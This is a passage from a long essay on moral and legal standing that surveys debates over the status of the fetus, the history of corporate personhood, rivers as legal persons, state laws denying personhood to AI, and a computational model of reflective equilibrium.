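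Lawyers still argue about whether quickening mattered because the fetus began to count at that point, or only because it was the first good evidence that the fetus was alive, at a time when nobody had a better test. If quickening was only evidence, better science should have moved the line earlier. It is less clear that science was relevant if quickening was when the fetus began to count.

### What embryology removed

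Karl Ernst von Baer described the mammalian egg in 1827, and in 1876 Oscar Hertwig reported watching the nuclei of sperm and egg unite in a sea urchin. Embryologists found that development is gradual, with no moment at 40 or 80 days when a formless mass becomes a body. They also learned that a fetus moves for weeks before the woman can feel it, so the timing of quickening, when she first feels movement, depends partly on her and on where the placenta lies.

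These discoveries discredited the old markers without supplying a new one. Fertilisation produces a new human organism with its own genome, and opponents of abortion reasonably point out that no later change is so abrupt. Their critics reply that an organism may exist before it has moral standing, and that an embryo can still split into twins for about two weeks. Others draw the line at the start of brain activity, viability (the ability to survive outside the womb) or birth. Embryologists can date all these events fairly well, but that doesn't settle which one matters morally.

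In the United States, doctors led the campaign to protect the fetus from fertilisation onward. At the urging of Horatio Storer, a Boston physician, the American Medical Association set up a committee on abortion in 1857. In its report two years later, the committee blamed the frequency of abortion partly on a mistaken belief, "even among mothers themselves", that the fetus is not alive before quickening. It also called the law inconsistent for recognising a fetus's rights in civil matters, such as inheritance, without protecting its life. Singer would recognise both arguments, since the doctors were correcting a factual error and demanding consistency.

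The historian James Mohr argues that trained physicians also wanted to drive out midwives and other competitors, and that some feared Catholic immigrants would outbreed Protestants. Other historians think the doctors meant what they said about fetal life. Both could be true, and self-interest would not make their argument any weaker.

Changes in the law did not closely follow the science. Parliament made abortion before quickening a crime in 1803, a generation before von Baer found the egg, though it punished abortion after quickening more severely. Connecticut passed the first American abortion statute in 1821 but did not punish abortion before quickening until 1860. By 1868 three-quarters of the states punished abortion at every stage.

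A century later, in 1970, the American Medical Association changed its position and adopted resolutions treating abortion as a medical procedure that a doctor could perform in accordance with state law. No discovery in embryology explains the change. The association's committee noted a "remarkable shift in testimony" within six months and thought that rapid changes in state law had influenced it. Doctors had pressed legislators to change the law in the 1850s, but by 1970 many doctors seem to have changed their views in response to the law.

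The Catholic Church had long condemned abortion at every stage, but since 1591 it had reserved excommunication for abortions after the soul was thought to arrive. Pope Pius IX dropped that distinction in 1869. He did not declare that the soul arrives at conception, and in 1974 the Vatican still left the question open. It argued that even a doubt about whether the fetus is already a human person makes it wrong to risk killing one. This argument depends less on biology than on how one weighs the risk of killing a person against the burden that continuing a pregnancy may place on the woman.

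### What courts and voters decided

In the half-century after 1973, courts and voters in three countries gave six different answers.

| Decision | Status of the fetus | Abortion early in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1973 | not a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment | a constitutional right |
| West Germany, 1975 | has a constitutional right to life | a crime, except on grounds such as danger to health or serious hardship |
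| Ireland, 1983 | has a right to life equal to the mother's | a crime, except to save her life |
| Germany, 1993 | still has a constitutional right to life | unlawful, but unpunished in the first 12 weeks if the woman has had counselling |
| Ireland, 2018 | constitutional right to life removed | legal on request up to 12 weeks, from 2019 |
| United States, 2022 | left open | left to each state |

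The American and West German courts ruled only 25 months apart, and their rulings differed largely because of each country's constitution and history. The American justices noted that the Constitution nearly always uses "person" in ways that apply only after birth. They said they "need not resolve the difficult question of when life begins", and held that a state's interest in protecting potential life became compelling at viability. The German constitution gives "everyone" a right to life, and the German judges held that "everyone" includes the unborn. They explained that the constitution's drafters had included this right because the Nazis had destroyed lives they considered worthless.

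In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) overruled *Roe* because the majority found no right to abortion in the Constitution's text or in American tradition. The majority took no position on whether a fetus has the rights people have after birth, or when in pregnancy it might gain them. The three dissenters thought the earlier rule had struck a fair balance between fetal life and the woman's freedom. The Mississippi law at issue banned most abortions after 15 weeks. Legislators had listed milestones in fetal development, including a heartbeat at five or six weeks and a human form at twelve, but none at fifteen. The 15-week limit, like viability, was a compromise and did not follow from any fact about the fetus.

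Irish voters reversed their position on abortion without any new biological facts about the fetus. In 1983, 66.9 per cent voted to put the right to life of the unborn into the constitution, and in 2018, 66.4 per cent voted to take it out. By then the Catholic Church had lost much of its authority, and many people had been shaken by the death in 2012 of Savita Halappanavar, who developed sepsis after a hospital refused to end her pregnancy during a miscarriage. Many of those who voted for repeal may have valued the fetus no less than voters had in 1983, and may instead have changed their minds about what the law could require of women.

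### Thomson's violinist

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson explained in "A Defense of Abortion" (1971) how someone could do that. She granted, for the sake of argument, that a fetus is a person from conception. She asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist whose kidneys have failed. Music lovers have kidnapped you because only you have the right blood type, and he will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. The violinist is a person with a right to life, but Thomson thought you could still disconnect yourself, because a right to life doesn't include a right to use someone else's body.

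Critics reply that the example fits pregnancy after rape much better than other pregnancies, that parents owe their children more than strangers owe each other, and that many abortions kill the fetus instead of merely withdrawing support. Thomson answered some of these objections with further examples. She also agreed that some abortions would be indecent, such as one in the seventh month to avoid postponing a trip abroad.

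Even if the argument fails, many people reason in a similar way, so we can't infer their view of the fetus from the law they support. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, about a third of American adults agreed at least somewhat both that a fetus is a person with rights and that the decision to have an abortion should belong solely to the pregnant woman. In 1993, the German court similarly kept the fetus's right to life but accepted that the state might protect the fetus better by counselling women than by threatening them with punishment.

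A government can also ban abortion without believing that a fetus counts for its own sake. Romania's communist government banned most abortions in 1966 because it wanted a higher birth rate.

### Frozen embryos in Alabama

Disputes about frozen embryos test what people think about an embryo's standing more cleanly than disputes about abortion, because nobody's body has to sustain a frozen embryo. In December 2020, a patient at a hospital in Mobile, Alabama, entered a fertility clinic through an unsecured doorway and picked up several frozen embryos. The cold burned the patient's hand, and the patient dropped the embryos, killing them. Three couples sued the clinic under an 1872 law that lets parents claim damages for the death of a "minor child". In *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.* (2024), the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that they could sue under that law.

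Everyone, including the clinic's lawyers, agreed that an embryo is a human life that begins at fertilisation, and disagreed only about whether the word "child" covered an embryo outside the womb. The majority thought the word's ordinary meaning did cover it, and cited an 1864 dictionary that mentions a woman being "with child". Justice Greg Cook, dissenting, cited the same entry because it adds that people apply the word to infants "from their birth".

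The court had approached this result in short steps. In 2006 Alabama's legislators changed the homicide law to allow the prosecution of attackers who killed a fetus in the womb. In 2011 the court reasoned that the civil law should match, and let parents sue over the death of a fetus too young to survive birth. In 2024 it saw no reason to treat an embryo differently because it was outside the womb. Justice Will Sellers objected that the 2006 legislators had wanted to protect the unborn from violence against their mothers and had not been considering frozen embryos. As in the example of the cases at 4 and 6, a frozen embryo is much closer to a fetus in the womb than to the born children whom the 1872 law plainly covered.

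But the majority had an argument that didn't depend on precedent alone. The couples pointed out that if "child" excluded anyone unborn and outside a womb, it would also exclude a baby grown to full term in an artificial womb. Cook replied in effect that the old law had not foreseen this case and the legislature could deal with it when it happened. The majority thought the word "child" already covered it.

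Clinics feared lawsuits, and on 6 March, less than three weeks after the ruling, Alabama enacted a law to protect them, according to LegiScan's *AL SB159* (2024). National Law Review's *Alabama Legislature Moves to Shield IVF from "Personhood" Ruling* reports that the law gives people who provide or receive fertility services immunity from claims and prosecutions over the "damage to or death of an embryo". The legislators did not say whether an embryo is a child. A patient who wandered into a clinic and dropped an embryo could presumably still face a claim for the death of a child, even though a doctor who did the same would be immune.

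### American law in late 2026

Alabama is one of many states that recognise fetal rights in some form. *"Fetal Rights" Established by Law or Judicial Decision*, a May 2025 count by Pregnancy Justice, which opposes such laws, found that 17 states had established them in criminal law, some of them in civil law as well. In 38 states, prosecutors could bring homicide charges against someone who causes the loss of a pregnancy. Many people who favour legal abortion would still want to punish a man who kills a fetus by attacking a pregnant woman, so these laws too are an imperfect guide to what people think a fetus is.

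Campaigners for fetal personhood have had less success recently in state legislatures. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, counted 36 personhood bills in the first five months of 2026, none of which had become law by 3 June. Thirteen states had total abortion bans at that time. Wyoming's supreme court struck down a total ban in January because the state constitution lets citizens make their own healthcare decisions. The legislature soon passed a six-week ban, which a judge blocked in April, according to *2026 Repro Wrap Up* (Davis, Lubinsky and colleagues, 2026), a review by a group that campaigns for abortion rights.

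In November, four states voted on abortion. Virginia and Nevada added abortion rights to their constitutions, Missouri rejected a ban on most abortions, and Idaho voted to keep its near-total ban (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins*, 2026). The Missouri measure would also have restricted medical treatment for transgender minors, so that vote was not purely about abortion.

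Supporters of embryo personhood have made some progress elsewhere. In June the federal health department announced grant guidelines for its embryo adoption programme that adopt the idea that frozen embryos are already children (Religion Unplugged, *Beyond The Abortion Debate*, 2026). Rinkunas (2026), in *Arizona Man Appeals $67,000 Award Over Ex-Wife's Abortion*, reports that the man is appealing because the judge did not declare an eight-week embryo a person.

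Recognising embryos can also have effects that its supporters don't want. In *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws' Unknowns*, Weinstock (2026) describes a California couple with nine embryos stored in Michigan. They worried they could be liable if the embryos were harmed while crossing a state with a personhood law, so they asked the clinic to destroy them. The Alabama couples had also used fertility treatment, but they wanted the law to treat the loss of their embryos as the loss of children.

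### A valuable future or a present mind

Philosophers have tried to settle the question by asking what makes it wrong to kill someone whose standing nobody disputes. In "Why Abortion Is Immoral" (1989), Don Marquis argued that killing an adult is wrong because it takes away the experiences, projects and pleasures that would have made up the rest of that person's life. He concluded that killing a typical fetus is seriously wrong for the same reason, because it has the same kind of future. His argument doesn't require that a fetus is a person or has a soul, or that membership of our species matters in itself. It also easily explains why killing a baby is wrong. Marquis argued that it doesn't condemn contraception, because before fertilisation no single being exists who would lose the future.

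In "On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion" (1973), Mary Anne Warren argued that full moral rights belong to persons. She imagined a space traveller who meets unknown beings and has to decide how to treat them. The traveller would look for signs of consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness, not for human genes. Warren did not require a person to have all five traits, but she thought that a being with none could not be a person, and that an early fetus has none. She thought the usual argument against abortion relies on two meanings of "human", one biological and one moral.

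An ordinary adult has both a valuable future and a mind that can already reason. Marquis judges new cases by the first feature and Warren by the second, much as two image classifiers trained on the same photos of cows on grass could learn to recognise different things, one the cows and the other the grass. A fetus has the first feature but not the second, and people who disagree about abortion can't agree on how to label that case.

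Newborns are a difficult case for Warren's view because they can't reason or think about themselves. She accepted that they are not yet persons, but thought it usually wrong to kill them because other people care about them and would be willing to raise them. Many readers find this inadequate, since it seems to protect the baby for other people's sake. Warren later treated birth itself as more important, because a born baby can have its own place in a community and others can protect it without overriding a woman's control of her body.

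Marquis's argument is harder to apply to early embryos, because if an embryo can still become twins, it is unclear whose future it has. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues more generally that a future matters less to a being with no psychological connection to it, and a fetus without a mind has no such connection. Marquis could point to a suicidal teenager who wants nothing from the future but would still lose a great deal by dying. McMahan could reply that the teenager already has a mind, with memories and attachments that would continue into that future.

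People also ask whether you would save one child or a tray of a hundred embryos from a burning clinic. Almost everyone would choose the child. That is some evidence that we don't regard embryos as children, but it isn't conclusive. Most parents would also save their own child before several strangers, without believing that strangers have lower moral status.

### Fetal pain

If moral standing depends on sentience, scientists may still be able to find out when a fetus becomes sentient. For years, most medical bodies held that a fetus could not feel pain before about 24 weeks, because the nerve fibres that carry sensation had not yet connected to the cortex. In 2006, Stuart Derbyshire, a psychologist who supports abortion rights, argued that a fetus cannot feel pain at all, partly because pain requires a kind of understanding that develops only after birth.

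Derbyshire changed his mind, and in "Reconsidering Fetal Pain" (2020) he and John Bockmann, who opposes abortion, argued that the evidence no longer rules out pain before 24 weeks. From about 12 weeks, fibres from the thalamus, which relays sensation, start to reach the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex. Derbyshire and Bockmann suggested this might be enough for a raw feeling of pain without any ability to reflect on it, and that such a feeling would still matter morally. They thought doctors should consider pain relief for the fetus in some abortions.

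Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists disagreed in 2022, concluding that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before 28 weeks. Those who favour a later date say that nobody has shown that activity in the subplate produces experience, that a fetus can recoil or release stress hormones by reflex, and that it may be in a sleep-like state while in the womb. Those who favour an earlier date point to children born with almost no cortex, some of whom smile and cry at appropriate moments. As with newborns in the 1980s, every available sign of pain could occur without any feeling. Derbyshire also changed his mind partly about what counts as pain, which a brain scan alone could not have settled.

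The answer would affect only a minority of abortions. In the United States, about four in five take place by the ninth week, before the earliest date in this dispute, and about one in a hundred takes place from the twenty-first week onwards. Legislators who accept the same claim about pain can also draw different conclusions from it. Nebraska cited fetal pain in 2010 when it banned most abortions after 20 weeks. Utah passed a law in 2016 that required doctors to anaesthetise the fetus from the same point. Bentham took a similar position on animals, objecting to cruelty but not to painless slaughter.

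There is little direct evidence on whether learning about a fetus changes anyone's mind about abortion. Mary Gatter and colleagues studied more than 15,000 visits to clinics in Los Angeles, where women could choose whether to see their ultrasound scan. Of those who saw the scan, 98.4 per cent went on to have the abortion, compared with 99.0 per cent of those who didn't. But most of these women had made up their minds before they arrived, so the figures are weak evidence about people who are undecided. Derbyshire and Bockmann, who had examined the evidence on fetal pain much more closely than most people do, agreed on what it showed but wrote that they still disagreed about the morality of abortion.

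## Corporations: how legal persons without minds gained rights

Both sides of the abortion dispute care what a fetus is like, but American judges gave corporations rights without needing to ask what a corporation feels, since nobody thought one could suffer. The Supreme Court decided its first case on the constitutional rights of corporations in 1809, and the corporation won. As Winkler recounts in *We the Corporations* (2018), the Court's first case explicitly about the constitutional rights of Black Americans was *Dred Scott* in 1857, which Scott lost. Its first on women's rights came in 1873, when it ruled against Myra Bradwell, who wanted to practise law.

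### Owning land without dying

A Roman business partnership had to close when a partner died or went bankrupt. To avoid this, the Romans let some groups own property and make contracts in the group's name. The Catholic Church, Oxford University and the City of London later used the same arrangement to hold gifts of land.

Medieval church lawyers had to explain who owned a monastery's fields once all the monks who had received them were dead. In the 1240s Pope Innocent IV, a canon lawyer, described a body such as a monastery as a fictitious person. He meant this partly as a limit, since a bishop could excommunicate guilty monks but not the monastery, which had no soul.

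The English jurist William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* taught law to generations of Americans, called the corporation an "artificial person". It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued, but it could not commit treason, swear an oath or go to prison. Blackstone had reasons for keeping the analogy with a human being narrow. A corporation needed rights that let it hold property for longer than a human lifetime, but it had no body to beat or lock up.

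### Two centuries of court cases

American lawyers then took the analogy much further.

| Case | What corporations gained | Main argument | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809) | access to federal courts | the bank's members are citizens | citizenship of their own |
| *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) | protection of their charters against state legislatures | a charter is a contract | a share in government |
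| *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) and later rulings | equal protection and due process | "person" includes artificial persons | personal liberties, such as the right against self-incrimination |
| *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) | freedom to spend money on referendum campaigns | the public benefits from hearing the speech | a ruling on spending for or against candidates |
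| *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) | unlimited independent spending on elections | a corporation is an association of citizens | the right to donate directly to candidates |
| *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014) | a religious exemption under a federal statute | the exemption protects the owners' beliefs | a ruling for companies with publicly traded shares |

The case of 1809 began when Georgia taxed the Bank of the United States, the bank refused to pay, and a tax collector carried off two boxes of its silver. The bank wanted to sue in federal court, which heard suits between "citizens" of different states. Its lawyer, Horace Binney, argued that the Supreme Court should look through the corporation to the people behind it. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed, writing that a corporation was "certainly not a citizen", but that its members were. He never explained who the members were. If they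 included all the shareholders, the bank could have been shut out of federal court, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1806 that every plaintiff must come from a different state from every defendant, and at least one shareholder probably lived in Georgia.

In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature tried to turn Dartmouth College into a state university by rewriting its charter of 1769. Marshall ruled in 1819 that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair. This time he treated the corporation as separate from the people behind it, calling it an artificial being that has only the properties its charter gives it. He also thought the college could enforce the wishes of donors who had died, so the ruling is one way the law still protects the dead.

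The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868 to protect freed slaves, guarantees every "person" due process and equal protection of the laws. Roscoe Conkling, a former senator who had served on the committee that drafted it, represented the Southern Pacific Railroad before the Supreme Court in 1882. He produced an unpublished journal of the committee's meetings and falsely claimed that its members had changed "citizen" to "person" to include corporations. But lawyers had long used "person" to cover corporations, as Marshall had noted in 1809, so the railroad had an argument that didn't depend on Conkling's claim.

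That case ended without a ruling, and another of the railroad's cases reached the court in 1886. Before the lawyers spoke, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the justices didn't need to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to corporations, because they all thought it did. They then decided for the railroad on a different ground, that California officials had wrongly included its fences in a tax valuation. The court's reporter, Bancroft Davis, asked Waite whether to mention the announcement, and Waite left it to him. Davis put it in the headnote, the summary printed above the opinion. Harkins, in an article on the railroad cases, calls it "the erroneous headnote that became law". Winkler, in *The Untold Story of the Corporate Rights Movement* (2018), also calls it wrong, because the court had declined to rule on the question.

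Corporations would very likely have won the same rights within a few years even if Davis had left out the headnote. Although it misreported what the justices had decided, it reflected what they believed. In an 1888 opinion, Justice Stephen Field, who saw corporate rights as a defence against socialism, wrote that "person" undoubtedly included private corporations. Chief Justice Taney had used the drafters' supposed intentions to exclude human beings from general words, yet the justices of the 1880s read such words to include companies that the drafters had not had in mind.

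Winkler reports that between 1868 and 1912 the Supreme Court decided 28 Fourteenth Amendment cases on the rights of African Americans and 312 on those of corporations. The count comes from *The Fourteenth Amendment and the States* (1912) by Charles Wallace Collins, a lawyer and critic of the amendment. He found 604 cases in all, so about 4.6 per cent of them concerned African Americans' rights. In a 1938 dissent, Justice Hugo Black put the share far lower, at less than half of one per cent. Collins's count includes cases regardless of who won, and companies lost many of theirs. But in these years the court upheld racial segregation while striking down minimum wage laws and a law on the weight of loaves of bread.

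The same court gave corporations rights connected with property but refused them rights of personal liberty, such as free speech, a limit that now seems surprisingly strict. According to Winkler, it was the liberal courts of the mid-twentieth century that extended liberty rights to corporations. Newspapers were corporations, and so was the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, whose membership lists Alabama demanded in the 1950s. Protecting their readers and members made sense. But the justices rarely distinguished between kinds of corporation, so a precedent set for a civil rights group could help a bank. This resembles the chaining by which speakers extend words, because each case was close to the one before, yet the bank ended up far from Blackstone's artificial person.

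In *Bellotti*, several companies wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax in Massachusetts. Justice Lewis Powell asked whether the Constitution protects that kind of speech, rather than whether companies have a right to free speech. He thought voters had an interest in hearing it, whoever paid for it. Two years earlier, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader had used a similar argument to win people the right to see drug price advertisements. Justice William Rehnquist dissented in *Bellotti*, citing *Dartmouth College* to argue that a corporation has only the properties its charter gives it. He added that a business doesn't need political speech to do business.

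Citizens United was a non-profit group that had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton. The Supreme Court majority treated corporations as associations of citizens who do not lose their right to speak by joining together. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that corporations have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires". The majority could accept this, because its argument rested on the rights of the people who form corporations, not on whether corporations have minds.

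In 2011 the justices unanimously rejected a claim that did depend on the company being like a person. AT&T wanted to keep documents secret under a law protecting "personal privacy", and argued that because "person" included corporations, "personal" must too. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that an adjective can mean something different from its related noun, as "corny" has little to do with corn.

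Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with 23,000 employees, objected on religious grounds to covering some contraceptives in its health plan. The Supreme Court majority held that protecting the company's religious freedom protected the family that owned it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that owners incorporate a business to separate themselves from it and escape responsibility for its debts. She asked why the separation should hold only when it suits them.

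### Fiction, association or real agent

Lawyers have explained these rights with three theories. Under the fiction theory, which Innocent IV and Rehnquist both drew on, a corporation is a legal device with whatever powers the state gives it. Under the association theory, it is a group of people who keep their own rights when they act together. The German jurist Otto von Gierke held that it is a real entity with a will of its own, which the law recognises but does not create.

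Winkler found that judges tended to give a corporation fewer rights when they treated it as a person separate from its members, and more when they focused on its members instead. In *The Long History of Corporate Rights* (2018), he cites an 1839 ruling that a corporation could not claim its members' privileges as citizens, because its contracts were its own and not theirs. A constitutional amendment declaring that corporations aren't people might therefore not undermine the argument of *Citizens United*, even though critics often blame that decision on the idea that they are.

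The philosopher John Dewey complained in 1926 that lawyers had used each theory to reach opposite results. We would expect this if the old concept of a person left open whether corporations counted, as Waismann's view suggests. But judges were still limited by the purposes they could appeal to, such as protecting outsiders from biased local courts. These purposes explain the rulings better than any theory of what a corporation is.

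Christian List and Philip Pettit revived a version of Gierke's view in *Group Agency* (2011) but dropped his talk of a collective will. Their argument starts from a problem about voting. Suppose the three owners of a workshop must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should buy it if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss.

| | Serious danger? | Does it work? | Bearable loss? | Buy it? |
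|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Carla | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three vote against buying the device, but a majority accepts each of the reasons for buying it. A group that followed the majority on every question would contradict itself. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all members and all questions alike can guarantee consistent judgments on connected questions like these. To be consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. For example, if the workshop voted only on the three reasons and accepted what follows, it would buy a device that none of its owners wanted to buy.

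List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can be an agent, with beliefs and goals that nobody can infer from those of its members. It can make promises and deserve blame for breaking them. They think a group should have only those rights that serve the interests of individual people, and they don't conclude that it matters for its own sake. In a 2018 paper, List also argued that groups probably have no conscious experience, because their parts aren't integrated the way a brain's are. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is less sure, and argues that if consciousness is purely a matter of how physical parts interact, the United States is probably conscious.

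### Whether people think companies feel

Most people seem to agree with List. In experiments published in 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate how natural sentences sounded, from 1 to 7. "Acme Corp. wants to change its corporate image" scored about 6.6, but a sentence about Acme feeling excruciating pain scored about 2. People also found it more natural to say that Acme was upset about a court ruling than that it was "feeling upset". Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily ascribe beliefs and plans, but not experiences, to groups.

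Later experiments only partly supported them. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery noticed that the sentence with "feeling" did not mention the court ruling, so the two sentences differed in more than one word. When Adam Arico added the missing context, sentences about a company's feelings sounded much more natural. Bryce Huebner and colleagues found that students in Hong Kong were more willing than Americans to attribute feelings to groups. But Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols found that people often take such sentences to be about a group's members, so someone who says that Acme is feeling upset may just mean that its staff are upset.

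Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier asked about moral reactions instead of grammar, so their results are more useful here. They found that people got angry at companies that did wrong but felt little sympathy for companies that were victims. People appear to see companies as able to wrong others but not easily wronged themselves.

### A river with guardians

In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with rights, duties and liabilities. Two guardians speak for it, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori groups connected with the river. The law settled claims that Māori had pressed since the 1870s. Legally, the arrangement resembles a corporation's, since people act in the name of something that cannot speak.

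The Whanganui River was made a legal person for different reasons than companies were. Whanganui Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and have a saying that means "I am the river and the river is me". They had held this view for centuries, without any analogy to companies, and used legal personhood to make the state respect it. Singer extends moral concern only to sentient beings, so on his view the river has no more moral standing than a company. But many of the river's supporters think it counts for its own sake, which hardly anyone thinks about a company.

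Days after the New Zealand vote, an Indian court also declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months, after the state government asked who would be liable if the rivers flooded and killed people. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later, a state legislator, Hunter Abell, introduced a bill to deny legal status to nonhuman entities, calling it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The bill's list of excluded entities included AI, weather and atmospheric gases.

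### Laws against AI persons

Idaho had included AI in such a law in much the same way. The 2022 law, passed before ChatGPT existed, denied legal personhood to environmental features, inanimate objects, animals and AI, and its supporters were mainly worried about environmentalists and animal rights campaigners. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026, and legislators have introduced such bills in 12 states in all, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that the Tennessee bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2.

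Newer bills are mostly about AI itself. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, argues that only humans are made in God's image, and that a donkey that could speak would still not be human. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would also bar an AI from being anyone's spouse. In Oklahoma, Cody Maynard said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" (Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). His bill passed the Oklahoma House 94 to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after April. Ohio was unlikely to pass any substantial AI regulation before its December deadline (Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026).

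Many of these legislators want to stop companies from blaming their software. Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed in September that AI could not be considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Holding companies responsible is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't require a legislature to decide whether AI is conscious. Corporations are legal persons without feelings, and British law recognises octopuses as sentient without making them legal persons. A legislature could therefore deny AI personhood and leave the question of its sentience to researchers.

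Under these laws, judges can't extend personhood to AI case by case, as earlier judges did for corporations. The Regulatory Review complains that the laws close the question permanently, since none of them expires or provides for a scientific review, but a legislature can repeal its own laws. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it takes a judicial power away from the courts.

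AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws also do not address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. AI agents might therefore be able to act through a company that is already a legal person. Some of the newer bills would prevent this by barring AI from holding corporate office.

### Whether any of this is about moral standing

One view is that corporations gained legal rights without gaining moral standing. Shareholders who vote to dissolve a profitable company wrong nobody if they pay its debts and look after its staff, but the joint owners of a healthy horse would wrong it by torturing it, even if they all agreed to do so. Judges gave corporations rights for the sake of shareholders, donors, believers, voters and readers, who already had moral standing.

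Huemer took a centuries-long trend towards liberal reform as a sign that people were recognising moral truths. Corporate rights also grew for two centuries, with some setbacks, but no moral discovery explains that growth. Companies had good lawyers and a financial reason to keep suing. The comparison is limited, because Huemer's liberal reforms won over the public in many countries, while large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans opposed *Citizens United*. Still, a long series of court victories for a new kind of being would be poor evidence that the being deserved them.

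We can learn about moral standing from corporations because they separate being able to owe something to others from being owed something for one's own sake, two things that nearly always go together in human adults. In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that companies belong fully to the moral community because they act on intentions of their own. Few people have gone that far. People blame and punish companies but don't pity them, which suggests that most don't think having goals is enough for moral standing.

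This is some evidence about the machine imagined earlier, which has long-term plans and feels nothing when they fail. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company's plans always involve people who can lose their savings or jobs. Since we can protect those people directly, we have rarely had to ask whether frustrating the company's plans would matter if no person were affected. A machine with its own plans might have no shareholders or members. It would then have no rights under either the association theory or List and Pettit's appeal to individual interests, unless it counted as an individual itself.

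## Does careful reflection from different starting points converge?

The five histories contain few independent trials. In most countries that abolished slavery, people had heard the arguments from abroad, and the American judges who gave corporations rights built on each other's rulings. The ideal test of whether people who start with different views would come to agree would be to watch many societies reflect carefully without contact. Nobody can do that, but researchers have run much smaller trials. Some have run simple programmed reasoners from thousands of different starting positions. Others have given people the same moral problems in different orders.

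### Adjusting principles and judgments

Many philosophers think that careful moral reflection should aim at reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and judgments fit each other. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) recounts that Nelson Goodman first proposed the method as a way to justify rules of inference, and that John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics. You begin with judgments you are fairly confident about and look for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, you revise one of them, and you continue until nothing conflicts. The judgments can be about general matters as well as particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's view that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality".

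Suppose a man believes that only beings who can reason have moral standing, but also believes that newborns, who can't reason, have it. He can change the principle or decide that newborns lack standing. Careful reflection requires him to resolve the conflict but doesn't determine which belief he should give up, so two people who both reflect carefully might reach different conclusions.

### A reasoner in a computer

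Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a model that a computer can run. In the model, a topic is a list of sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. A reasoner's position consists of her commitments, which are the sentences she currently accepts, and her theory, which is a set of principles chosen from the same list. The theory has to be consistent, but the commitments may contain contradictions she hasn't noticed.

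The model scores a position on three qualities. Account is how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. Systematicity is how much the theory implies with how few principles. Faithfulness is how well her current commitments preserve the ones she began with. The total score is

Z = (a × account) + (s × systematicity) + (f × faithfulness),

where the weights a, s and f add up to 1. The program first holds the commitments fixed and finds the theory that gives the highest score. It then holds that theory fixed and finds the best commitments, and it alternates between the two until neither changes. The process always ends, because no step lowers the score and the number of possible positions is finite.

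Beisbart and colleagues use abstract sentences, but one of their examples fits disputes about moral standing if we replace those sentences with concrete claims. Suppose a woman at first believes that all five beings in this table have moral standing, and is considering two principles.

| Being | "All and only sentient beings have standing" | "All and only human beings have standing" |
|---|---|---|
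| Neanderthal | yes | unclear, because people disagree about whether Neanderthals were human |
| Pig | yes | no |
| Newborn baby | yes | yes |
| Newly fertilised embryo | no | yes |
| 20-week fetus | unclear, because scientists disagree about whether it can feel | yes |

Her five judgments are consistent, but neither principle implies all of them. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the program first adopts the principle about humans and adds a separate principle that Neanderthals have standing. It then removes the judgment about pigs. Next it removes the extra principle, because the theory is simpler without it, and finally the judgment about Neanderthals. The woman ends up excluding pigs and having no view about Neanderthals.

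At the first step, however, the principle about sentience, with a separate principle for 20-week fetuses, would have scored just as well. The program breaks such ties at random. If it had chosen these principles, she would have kept pigs and excluded embryos, despite starting with the same beliefs and knowing the same arguments. Both end points have the highest score available to her.

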